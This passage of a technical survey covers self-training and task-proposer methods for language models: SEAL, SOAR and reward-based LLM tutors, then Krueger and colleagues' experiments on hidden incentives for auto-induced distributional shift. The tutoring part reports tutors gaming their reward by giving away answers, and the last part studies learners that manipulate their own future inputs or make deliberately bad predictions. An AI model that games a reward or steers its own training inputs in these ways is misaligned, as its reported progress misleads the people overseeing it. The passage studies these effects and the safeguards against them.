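Outside these ranges the reward is −0.5. A lemma earns its maximum of 1 point when the solver's pass rate is 0.5. A lift earns 1 point at a pass rate of 0.1 and only 0.03 at 0.5. The program also rejects problems too similar to earlier ones.

On a set of 216 newer programming problems, the trained model solved 33.7% at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for AZR and 29.7% for the starting model. Ordinary training on 601 real problems reached 33.1%. Jana and colleagues chose the best version of the model from each run by its score on these same problems, so the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh ones. Over three runs, the model solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, while AZR's model solved none. It often failed a goalpost again later in training, so it solved them only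 occasionally and not reliably.

The goalposts seem to have helped more than the shape of the rewards. When Jana and colleagues replaced the two steps with a single step that rewarded only hard problems, the model scored 33.4% on the newer problems, almost the same as with two steps. A single step that aimed for a pass rate of 0.3 gave 32.4%, still better than AZR. But with the single step that rewarded only hard problems, the model solved only 2 goalposts, so the easier problems probably did help the model reach the hardest ones.

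Yet the proposer's reward doesn't depend on whether the solver gets closer to solving a goalpost. If the solver gets two lemmas right equally often, the proposer receives the same reward for both, even if only one of them prepares the solver for a goalpost. SOAR does reward improvement on hard problems directly, though Jana and colleagues point out that this is noisy and requires extra training.

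## SEAL: a model rewarded for how well it does after training on its own text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that computes the reward after training, whereas GASP computes the proposer's reward before the solver trains. In SEAL, a language model writes material to train on, and a copy of the model trains on it and takes a test. If the copy does better than the model did before, the model becomes more likely to write material of that kind.

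Zweiger and colleagues call this material a self-edit. In one experiment the self-edits were statements about a passage of text, and in another they were settings for training on puzzles that people had written. Although self-edits aren't always tasks, SEAL belongs with the task proposers because it uses a measured-gain reward. The writer and the learner start from the same weights, though Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher could write for a student model, as SOAR's teacher later did.

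### One self-edit from writing to reward

Each training example pairs a context C with a test τ. For instance, C might be a passage about a historical event and τ a handful of questions about it. The model, with weights θ, reads the passage and writes a self-edit SE. The program then fine-tunes a copy on the self-edit:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which here means training the copy to predict the text of the self-edit. The copy answers the questions without seeing the passage, and the self-edit earns

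r = 1 if θ′ does better on τ than θ, and r = 0 otherwise

After this inner loop, the outer loop updates the model to make it more likely to write the rewarded self-edit when it sees that passage. This second update starts from θ, not θ′, and the algorithm doesn't use the copy again after testing it. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, an account from the researchers' own university, the aim is for a model to update its weights permanently when it encounters new knowledge. While SEAL is learning to write self-edits, however, every inner-loop update is temporary.

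Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and a similar policy-gradient method for the outer loop, but training was unstable. They settled on ReST-EM, a simpler method that samples several self-edits, keeps the successful ones, and fine-tunes the model to produce them. This amounts to a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. A self-edit with a reward of 0 doesn't affect the update, so training treats one that ruins the copy the same as one that makes no difference.

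The reward depends on the model's weights in two ways. They determine what the self-edit contains, and they are also the weights the copy starts from. The full gradient of the average reward therefore has two parts:

∇E[r] = E[r × ∇ log p(SE | C)] + E[∇r]

The first part favours self-edits that the copy learned well from. The second would change the model so that it learns more from a given self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues can't differentiate the reward, so they treat it as a constant, which removes the second part. SEAL therefore trains the model to write better self-edits but doesn't directly train it to learn more from them.

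The same self-edit can also earn different rewards at different times, because a later version of the model may have already learned the information in the self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues therefore sample new self-edits in each round and test them on copies of the current model.

### Choosing how to train on puzzles

The first experiment used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each give a few examples of one grid turning into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Earlier work had shown that a model does better if it briefly trains on variations of a puzzle's examples, such as rotated or flipped grids, before answering.

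SEAL's model chose the settings for this training by filling in a short form, called a self-edit. The form had four yes-or-no choices about which variations to include, whether to train on all the text or only on the answers, a learning rate (the size of each training step), and the number of passes through the data. The model wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 puzzles. ReST-EM kept those whose copies solved the new grid, except for any that needed more than 375 training steps.

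Zweiger and colleagues then had the trained model write five self-edits for each of eight other puzzles, which made 40 in all:

| Method | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no weight update | 0 |
| Self-edits, no prior reinforcement learning | 20 |
| SEAL | 72.5 |
| Settings chosen by people | 100 |

SEAL's score of 72.5% corresponds to 29 successes out of 40, against 8 for the untrained writer. The model had only one billion parameters and could solve few ARC puzzles, so Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that it could solve with the best settings. The score therefore doesn't estimate how well SEAL would do on ARC as a whole.

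The settings people chose were the same for every puzzle, so SEAL's model could have done well by learning one good set of settings and using it every time. The experiment is good evidence that the reward can teach a model to choose better training settings, but not that the model learned to fit them to each puzzle.

### Writing notes on a passage

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had to learn facts from passages in SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The model was prompted to list implications of a passage. A copy of the model was trained on the passage and the list, then answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

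Here the reward was relative. The model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and the program tested each list with three separate fine-tuning runs. It kept the list with the best average score for each passage and fine-tuned the model on the 50 winners. After two such rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They trained a separate copy on each passage, and also tried training one copy on all 200 passages together. The figures are from the first version of the paper, from June 2025:

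| Training material | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's lists | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's lists | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Almost half of SEAL's improvement over that baseline came from adding a list, even without reinforcement learning, and the other 7.3 points came from reinforcement learning. SEAL leads GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only about seven questions out of 974 when a separate copy of the model learns each passage. Its lead is clearer when one copy learns all 200 passages, although self-edits were never rewarded for how well they worked in combination.

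The writer seems to have learned partly to write more. In an example from the paper, its list became much longer and more detailed over the two rounds. Zweiger and colleagues therefore tried asking for longer lists from the start, along with two other formats:

| What the prompt asked for | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
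| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt improved results more than two rounds of reinforcement learning on the original prompt. Reinforcement learning still helped with every format. Zweiger and colleagues report gains of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but their table shows a gain of only 2.5 points for the long list. The largest gain was for questions and answers, the format most like the tasks that other proposers write.

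### The cost of each reward

Evaluating one self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to fine-tune a model and then test it, whereas a program can often check a maths answer by matching a few characters. A round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three runs per self-edit required 750 fine-tuning runs. It took about six hours on two H100 GPUs and produced 50 examples for the model to learn from.

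To save compute, Zweiger and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for each copy instead of changing all 7 billion parameters. SEAL also needs questions for every passage, so it can't currently train on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. The designers would then have to ensure that scores didn't rise just because the questions got easier.

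### Forgetting under repeated self-edits

A model that updates itself permanently would have to absorb one passage after another. Zweiger and colleagues simulated this with a sequence of eight passages. The model wrote a self-edit for each, and this time each update started from the weights from the previous one. After every update, they retested the model on all the earlier passages.

Performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated, though it didn't collapse completely. SEAL's reward doesn't penalize this decline, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. During reinforcement learning, each copy of the model receives one self-edit and answers questions only about the passage that the self-edit covers. A self-edit that teaches this passage well therefore gets the same reward whether or not it overwrites information about other passages.

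Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise for retention. As one remedy, they propose reducing the reward when a self-edit makes the model worse at earlier tasks. This would require testing each copy on those tasks too, so every reward would take more computation.

### When the model also chooses the format

The large differences between prompts raise the question of whether a model could find a good format for itself. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model write a template before it saw any passage. The template contained an instruction for turning a passage into training text and the settings for fine-tuning on that text. The model then followed the instruction for each passage. One version gave the model no record of earlier templates. The other showed it the two best and two worst from an archive that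 initially held four formats from the SEAL paper and their scores.

In each round, the model wrote five templates and filled in each one three times for each of 50 passages, which gave 750 self-edits. For each passage, the program chose the two templates with the best results and the best text written from each. It then trained the model to produce those templates and texts. As in SEAL, it discarded the edited copies.

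Cheong and colleagues compared these versions with two of SEAL's fixed prompts on 200 other passages:

| Rounds of reinforcement | Implications (%) | Rewrites (%) | Own template, no archive (%) | Own template, archive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

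Without an archive, the model's own templates did about as well as the prompt for implications. They came to rely on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which probably preserved few of the facts needed to answer SQuAD's questions. With an archive, the model did much better but never matched the best score of the prompt for rewrites. Each score in the last two columns depends on a single template used for all 200 passages, so one bad template can greatly lower the score. The 4.4% came from a template whose learning rate was too high.

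Much of the archive's success came from the formats that people had put in it. The model settled on paraphrasing the passage and then listing its implications, which combines the two best formats in the archive. No template the model wrote displaced either of them. The recorded scores for those two formats came from SEAL's original experiments, which used a different model, so a new template had to beat results obtained under other conditions.

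The templates also became more alike in both versions. The average similarity of the instructions within a round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Cheong and colleagues blame the filtering method, which trains the model to imitate a few winners. They think an archive would need to reward novelty explicitly to prevent this.

The most surprising result is that scores with the prompt for rewrites fell steadily, whereas in SEAL they had risen from 49.4% to 55.6%. Cheong and colleagues changed several things from SEAL and didn't test the changes separately. They left the original passage out of the training text so that any gain would come from what the model wrote. They also used a newer model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, kept two self-edits per passage instead of one, and graded answers with a different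 model. The rewrites became shorter over the rounds. Cheong and colleagues suggest that shorter rewrites won more often because they contained fewer errors, which gradually taught the model to leave things out.

The decline also shows a gap in the reward, which measures how well a copy does after training on a self-edit but not how well the original model writes after the outer loop has trained it to produce that self-edit. Each self-edit that the program kept was among the best for its passage, yet training the model to write similar ones made its writing worse.

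### Which later performance counts

For a passage, the reward depends on how accurately copies of the model answer questions about that one passage immediately after being fine-tuned on that one self-edit. For a puzzle, it depends on the copy's answer for the new grid in the same puzzle. The incentivized episode therefore includes a change to the weights, unlike in AZR or R-Zero, but it ends when the copy finishes its test.

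That episode doesn't include anything the model does after the outer update. A self-edit that made a copy better at writing self-edits would earn nothing extra, because the copy never writes one. If reinforcing a self-edit made the original model write better ones in the next round, only the new self-edits would be rewarded for the improvement. The reward also doesn't measure what the copy has forgotten about other subjects, or whether it would still remember the passage after another update.

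## SOAR: a teacher paid for the student's improvement on hard problems

SEAL tests a self-edit on the passage or puzzle it was written for, whereas SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL) measures a student's gain on hard problems that the teacher never sees. Sundaram and colleagues suspected that a model could write useful practice for problems it can't solve. For example, a model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may be able to write exercises on the chain rule, because its original training data included many of them.

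### Problems the model failed 128 times

The teacher and student both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Sundaram and colleagues took problems from three collections of competition maths, had this model attempt each one 128 times, and kept those it never got right. They used half of these for training and half for testing:

| Collection | Problems attempted | Hard problems for training | Hard problems for testing |
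|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 359 | 360 |
| HARP | 4,768 | 714 | 714 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 158 | 158 |

The OlympiadBench problems are limited to those in English that have no pictures and whose answers a program can check. The MATH problems all come from the official test set. The model scored 60% on the official training set but only 37% on the test set, so it may have already seen some of the training problems.

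A model can fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it occasionally. If it gets a problem right once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in another 32 attempts. On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why the untrained model solves roughly 8% of the hard MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts. Even so, training directly on the hard problems soon stopped helping.

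SOAR's objective has an outer and an inner part. Let φ be the teacher's weights, θ the student's weights, and X a set of questions and answers that the teacher writes. The aim is to find

max over φ of E[R(θ′(X))], where θ′(X) = RL-update(θ, X)

R is accuracy on the hard training problems, and θ′(X) is the student after practising on X.

### One reward worked by hand

The teacher receives the same prompt at every step. It lists seven topics and asks for one original problem that takes at least two or three steps of reasoning, together with its answer. The prompt contains no example problems because, in early tests, a teacher given examples often ended up copying them.

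The program groups the teacher's questions into four sets of 64. It trains four copies of the current student on each set for ten updates, with eight questions in each update. It rewards answers that match the teacher's, without checking whether the teacher's answers are right. The 16 trained copies and the current student then attempt the same 64 problems, drawn at random from the hard training problems.

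Suppose the original student solves 1 of the 64, and the trained students get these results:

| Set | Hard problems solved by its four students | Average gain in problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 1.5 | 0.023 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| C | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.25 | −0.004 |

The reward is the average gain divided by 64. With only one student per set, set A's reward could have been anywhere from −0.016 to 0.047, depending on which of its four students the program trained.

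The policy gradient weights each set by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other three sets. For set A, that average is 0.004, so its advantage is about 0.020, and the update makes all 64 of its questions more likely. Set D has an advantage of −0.017.

If the teacher's output doesn't follow the required format, the program discards it and samples again. Discarding outputs can distort a policy gradient, but Sundaram and colleagues prove that it doesn't do so here. Let π₀ be the teacher's original distribution and S the set of correctly formatted outputs. An accepted output z then has probability π(z) = π₀(z)/π₀(S), so

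∇ log π(z) = ∇ log π₀(z) − ∇ log π₀(S)

The last term is the same for every accepted output, and the update multiplies it by the sum of the advantages. When each set's baseline is the average of the others, the advantages sum to zero, as they do in the example, where they are 1.25, 0.58, −0.75 and −1.08 in units of 1/64. The term therefore disappears, and the program can ignore the discarded outputs. In practice this worked better than rewarding the teacher for using the right format.

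### Promoting a trained student

The program normally discards all 16 trained students after each step and starts the next step from the same original student. If it always did this, the student would never receive more than ten updates, and the teacher could keep earning rewards for the same lesson.

SOAR therefore averages the teacher's rewards over the last three steps. When this average exceeds 0.01, or about two-thirds of a problem out of 64, a trained student becomes the new starting point. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion. In the example, the average reward across the four sets is 0.009. If the averages for the two previous steps were 0.012 and 0.013, the moving average would be 0.011, enough for a promotion. SOAR would take set A, which has the highest reward, and promote a student with the median gain, one that solved three problems, instead of the lucky one that solved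 four.

Later rewards measure the gain over the promoted student, so questions that don't improve that student further get no reward. In one run on HARP, the teacher's reward rose steadily from step 18 to step 27, fell after the promotion, fluctuated for about 50 steps, and rose again from step 80 to the second promotion at step 86. Since a promotion lowers later rewards, a teacher that planned across many steps might do better by delaying it. No run had more than four promotions in its 200 steps.

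The teacher's questions changed after promotions. In examples from one run on HARP, the teacher began with word problems, such as finding the area of a path one metre wide around a rectangular garden. Later it wrote shorter questions full of equations, including one about finding the roots of a cubic polynomial. Teachers trained without promotions wrote less useful questions, which suggests teachers benefit from having to adapt to a better student.

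### Gains on held-out problems

A set that leads to a promotion joins the "promotion questions", which numbered 128, 192 or 256 by the end of a run. To test these questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the promotion questions and the hard training problems. They compared it with copies trained only on the hard problems, or on the hard problems and some real, easier ones. They also tested the promoted students directly.

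This table gives the share of held-out hard problems that each student solved at least once in 32 attempts, a measure called pass@32. On OlympiadBench, the first of two figures is for questions or students from the MATH runs and the second for those from the HARP runs:

| Training | MATH (%) | HARP (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
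| Promoted student | 18.1 | 11.8 | 9.9, 11.7 |
| Hard problems and promotion questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6, 12.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 real HARP problems | 23.0 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 real MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

Adding the promotion questions raised the number of problems solved from about 35 to 68 out of 360 on MATH, and from about 59 to 88 out of 714 on HARP. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, rising from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP. But on MATH, where students practised on the promotion questions before moving to the hard problems, they kept improving after the move. The questions had apparently made the hard problems easier to learn from.

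No teacher had been rewarded for progress on OlympiadBench, but the student still gained 3.7 points there with questions from the MATH runs and 5.1 with questions from the HARP runs, or about six and eight more problems out of 158. These gains are only slightly larger than the spread between training runs, so they are weaker evidence than the gain on MATH.

On MATH, the promotion questions achieved 75% of the improvement from adding all 6,750 real problems, but 128 real problems chosen at random did better than the promotion questions. On HARP, the promotion questions did slightly better than 128 real MATH problems and much better than 128 real HARP problems, which hardly helped, but adding all the real MATH problems helped about twice as much as adding the promotion questions. SOAR is for cases where no good collection of easier problems exists. A team that already has one would probably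 do at least as well by using it, and wouldn't have to train a teacher.

The figures for promotion questions come from only two of the four teachers trained on each benchmark, because Sundaram and colleagues left out runs with too few promotions. This could make SOAR look more reliable than it is. But the choice of runs doesn't explain the improvement, because students trained on 128 new questions sampled from each of the four final teachers reached 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP.

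When Sundaram and colleagues tested a trained teacher on the hard MATH problems, it did no better than the original model. They conclude that writing useful practice questions and solving hard problems are largely separate abilities. Students trained on questions from an untrained teacher sometimes did as well as those trained on a trained teacher's questions, but their results varied more on MATH. Training seems to have made the teacher write useful questions more consistently, without giving it a new skill.

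### The same system with a learnability reward

To test how much the reward matters, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with the same procedure and settings but replaced the student's measured gain with a pass-rate reward. They used AZR's formula with 32 attempts at each question instead of eight, and counted an attempt as correct if it matched the teacher's answer. Every question in a set then received the set's average reward.

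The paper's formula for this reward favours questions that are harder than those the student gets right about half the time, which are the ones it favours according to the project page. With 32 attempts, the average reward peaks at a pass rate of about 0.11, compared with 0.26 for AZR's eight attempts. The average reward is about 0.87 at a pass rate of 0.11 and 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.5.

The test used 128 questions from each teacher. The figures are pass@32, with the standard deviation across training runs:

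| Test problems | SOAR's teachers (%) | Learnability teachers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 14.1 ± 7.5 |
| HARP | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| OlympiadBench, SOAR's teachers trained on MATH | 9.0 ± 4.0 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| OlympiadBench, SOAR's teachers trained on HARP | 11.1 ± 2.9 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |

One of the three learnability teachers wrote questions that produced little or no progress on any of the three benchmarks, while some of the others' questions worked very well. Questions from different SOAR teachers, however, led to similar learning curves. Three teachers are too few to estimate how often a learnability reward fails, but the SOAR and learnability teachers differed more clearly in consistency than in average scores.

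The questions also differed in variety. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. It would be 1 for 128 copies of one question and 128 for 128 completely unrelated questions. They also had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether each question was well posed (complete and solvable) and whether the teacher's answer was correct:

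| Source of the questions | Vendi score | Well posed (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.91 | 53.6 | 23.2 |
| SOAR's teachers | 31.99 (MATH), 34.66 (HARP) | 70.0 | 36.5 |
| Promotion questions | 28.33 | 64.6 | 32.8 |
| Learnability teachers | 10.82 | 63.5 | 55.5 |

The learnability teachers lost about 70% of the original model's variety, and the loss continued as their reward rose. SOAR's teachers kept nearly all of it. (The paper's text gives the promotion questions a slightly higher score, 31.75, than its table does.)

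Much of this is probably because the two rewards treat repetition differently. A pass-rate reward scores each question separately, so a teacher that finds a type of question at the right difficulty can write it 64 times and earn the full reward for each copy. A reward based on measured improvement depends on what the student learns from the whole set, and 64 near-copies are likely to teach it less than 64 different questions.

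The result doesn't necessarily apply to AZR or R-Zero, because both have safeguards that the learnability teachers lacked. AZR's proposer gets past tasks as input and must write something different, and R-Zero's challenger loses reward for repetition. Both systems also reward each question separately, whereas the learnability teachers received only an average reward for each set.

Sundaram and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. In their February 2026 abstract, they described measured gain as better than the "intrinsic reward schemes" of earlier self-play, a term that also covers rewards such as agreement with a majority vote. In their later abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they compare it with "intrinsic learnability rewards", the kind they tested.

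### Why wrong answers did little harm

Only 32.8% of the promotion questions had correct answers, yet the student learned more from these questions than from the learnability teachers' questions, 55.5% of which had correct answers. Some promotion questions didn't make sense. One asked for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), without giving a value for f(x), and listed the answer as 2.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that has stopped improving, a question's structure and content matter more than whether its answer is correct. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers, because the learnability teachers' questions were also much less varied. A more direct test would train new students on the same promotion questions with corrected answers. If the corrections made no difference, correctness would matter little.

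Another possible explanation is the student's training method, which compares 32 attempts at the same question. If none of them matches the teacher's wrong answer, the attempts mostly earn equal rewards and the question has little effect. A wrong answer does harm when the student sometimes gives it too, because training then reinforces the mistake. A set could therefore contain many wrong answers and still be useful, as long as the student would rarely give most of them.

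This may also explain why the learnability teachers' answers were more often correct. Their reward was 0 for any question whose listed answer the student never reached, so they usually got no reward for a question with an absurd answer. SOAR's reward penalises a wrong answer only if it makes the student worse at the hard problems.

Students received a small reward for putting any answer, even a wrong one, in the required box. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the improvement, though, because students trained only on the hard problems could also receive this formatting reward.

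### Cost and scale

Each run of SOAR took 48 to 60 hours on 32 H100 or H200 GPUs, which is roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. The published algorithm trains 16 students at each of 200 steps, or 3,200 students in total, to produce a few hundred useful questions. Training one fresh student for the final tests took about 96 GPU-hours.

Sundaram and colleagues tested whether more compute would let direct training catch up with SOAR. They quadrupled the number of attempts at each hard problem, which raised pass@32 on MATH from 9.6% to 12.4%, still well below the 18.9% with promotion questions. Results varied widely across these runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. If compute also quadrupled, each run used about 400 GPU-hours, about a quarter of what it takes to train a SOAR teacher. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate increase in compute isn't enough, but not whether direct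 training would catch up if it used as much compute as SOAR. Training for longer on the hard problems made the student's test results worse.

The team also tried having the teacher write each question, then its answer in a separate turn, so that the program wouldn't need to discard badly formatted outputs. No teacher trained this way got more than one promotion, and students trained on their questions scored at most 11.4% on MATH.

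All the published experiments use a 3-billion-parameter model and maths problems. In the undated slides *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram mentions new results showing the same trends in 8-billion-parameter models, but gives no figures. The slides list subjects other than maths and programming as an open question. SOAR needs hard problems with known answers to measure the student's progress, but it doesn't need a way to check the teacher's answers.

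### Tutors that can tell the student the answer

A teacher rewarded for a student's improvement might give away the answers to the test. This is difficult in SOAR because the teacher never sees the hard problems. It could reproduce some from memory, since they come from public collections, but the final results use a separate half of the problems. By contrast, a tutor that discusses a problem with a student can work out the answer and tell the student.

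In two studies from October 2026 that address this problem, a language model tutors another language model in conversation, and reinforcement learning rewards the tutor for the student's improvement. The student's weights never change. It learns only "in context", meaning that the conversation affects its later answers only while the text remains in its input.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes an earlier tutoring system, TutorRL, that tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, while the tutor's words were still in the student's context. The tutor could most easily get a high reward by stating the solution, so TutorRL also penalized giving away the answer. Its designers had to balance this penalty against the reward for learning.

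Macina and colleagues changed the test instead. The student discusses one problem with the tutor, then attempts a variant with different numbers or a different story. During the test, a placeholder replaces everything the tutor wrote, so the student sees only its own side of the conversation. They built a dataset of 8,671 pairs of problems for this test.

The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the variant 16 times without tutoring and 16 times after it. If its pass rate rises from p_pre to p_post, the gain is

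gain = (p_post − p_pre)/(1 − p_pre)

An increase from 4 correct attempts to 10 gives (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5. An increase from 12 to 14 also gives 0.5, because in both cases the tutor has closed half of the gap to a perfect pass rate. If the pass rate falls, the tutor receives the plain difference, which is negative. The program reduces positive rewards when the tutor uses too many words in its messages or private reasoning.

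The new test removed the advantage of telling the student the answer, but a tutor trained with only this reward still gave the solution in 61% of conversations. Its students improved as much as those of a tutor that wasn't allowed to give solutions. Macina and colleagues explain that language models start with a strong tendency to answer questions, and training doesn't remove a tendency that doesn't lower the reward. Giving the solution can also still help in one way. The tutor's messages are hidden during the test, but a student that copied the tutor's method into its own reply can still see it.

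They therefore added two conditions, which another language model checks. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution or leave the student with only a trivial step. A conversation that breaks either condition gets a fixed penalty, however much the student improves. Because giving away the solution no longer raises the gain, there is no need to balance the conditions against the gain, and the same settings worked for tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

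*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the original problem as the test and left the conversation visible, so its reward could still favour a teacher that gives away the answer. To counter this, a language model checks each of the teacher's messages and withholds any that reveal the final answer from the student. The teacher instead gets a scripted reply asking it not to show the answer.

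Blocked messages can't help the student, so the training algorithm gives them a return of zero, even if the student eventually does well. It then computes each message's advantage by subtracting the average return for the same turn in other conversations about the same problem. Suppose the teacher's third message is blocked in one conversation but gets through in three others, where the student's accuracy rises by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The blocked message has an advantage of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 before scaling, so training makes it less likely.

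This check is narrower than the one in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Xu and colleagues allow partial solutions and intermediate calculations, so a teacher could still do nearly all the work and leave the student only the last step. Because the test repeats the same problem, a high score doesn't show that the student could solve a similar one.

Xu and colleagues mainly wanted the teacher to adapt to different students. They gave most of their simulated students a preferred style of help, such as comparing two approaches or breaking the problem into smaller goals, and a second check blocked messages that didn't match it. The student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, solved 36% of the test problems unaided, 48.6% with help from an untrained 8-billion-parameter teacher, and 69.0% with help from the same teacher after training on several kinds of student. With a teacher trained only with a student that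 had no preferences, it solved 52.0%.

Some of this improvement comes from learning which messages the checks let through. But the teacher trained on several kinds of student also did better with the student that had no preferences. That student solved 76.2% of the problems with this teacher's help, compared with 63.1% with help from the teacher trained only with that student. People preferred the trained teacher to the untrained one in 79.6% of pairs.

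Neither tutor can make its student easier to teach in later conversations, because the student starts each one with the same weights and an empty context. SOAR's teacher can change the student it later teaches, but only through a promotion.

Macina and colleagues also found that their tutor learned to favour teaching methods that work quickly. It more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, although the reward did not explicitly include this. It also stopped using methods that gradually withdraw help, such as setting work for the student to do alone. They attribute this to the length of the episode, since learning to work independently helps students mainly on later problems, while the tutor's reward depends on a test given right after one conversation.

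## Krueger's test of whether learners act for the sake of later episodes

The tutor trained by Macina and colleagues gave up methods whose benefits would have come after the test. A proposer that keeps the same solver can be rewarded for such benefits in later episodes. Whether it learns to pursue them depends on the training algorithm, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed with very small agents in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, the founding experiment on the question. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019.

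Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs that the learner causes. For example, a news site's recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its readers, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The shift can also be beneficial, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. A task proposer causes this shift whenever the solver trains on its tasks, because its next tasks go to a changed solver.

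Krueger and colleagues separate the existence of an incentive from its effect on a learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A learner can also fail to pick up the behaviour because the problem is too hard, so they built tests simple enough to rule that out.

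### A game against one's own past

In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs it half a point now and gives it a whole point in the next round. Every round also has a fixed charge of half a point, which gives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has just cooperated and has two rounds left:

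| Choices | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, defect | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating in the first round adds half a point to the total. Over a long game, always cooperating earns an average of 0 per round, while always defecting earns an average of −1/2.

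The agent can't see what it did last round, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor, the weight that training gives to later rewards, to zero. If the incentivized episode ends with the round, the agent should learn to defect. It passes the test if it does and fails if it mostly cooperates.

A second test uses prediction instead of rewards. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error in the next round.

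### Why plain policy gradients defect

The agents trained with a plain policy gradient learned to defect, and the ordinary predictors also passed their test. As in Carlsmith's game of taking 1 point or giving 10, the selfish choice earns more whatever happened before, here by half a point. If the agent cooperates with probability q, the average update to its policy is therefore proportional to

q(1 − q) × (−1/2)

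This is negative for any q between 0 and 1, so training always pushes towards defection on average. A single update can go the other way, since an agent that defects twice in a row gets −1/2 the second time, which on its own makes defection slightly less likely. But cooperating in that round would have earned −1 and discouraged cooperation twice as much.

### Selection among many learners

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, without changing the rewards or the discount factor. This method trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it compares the learners' rewards from the last step alone, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the learning rates.

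With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated. The predictors also began to make deliberately bad guesses. One reason is that selection compares whole policies, while the policy gradient compares two actions in the same round. An agent that cooperates with probability q in every round averages (q − 1)/2 points. One that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. The more cooperative agent tends to have the higher reward in any given round because it probably cooperated in the round before.

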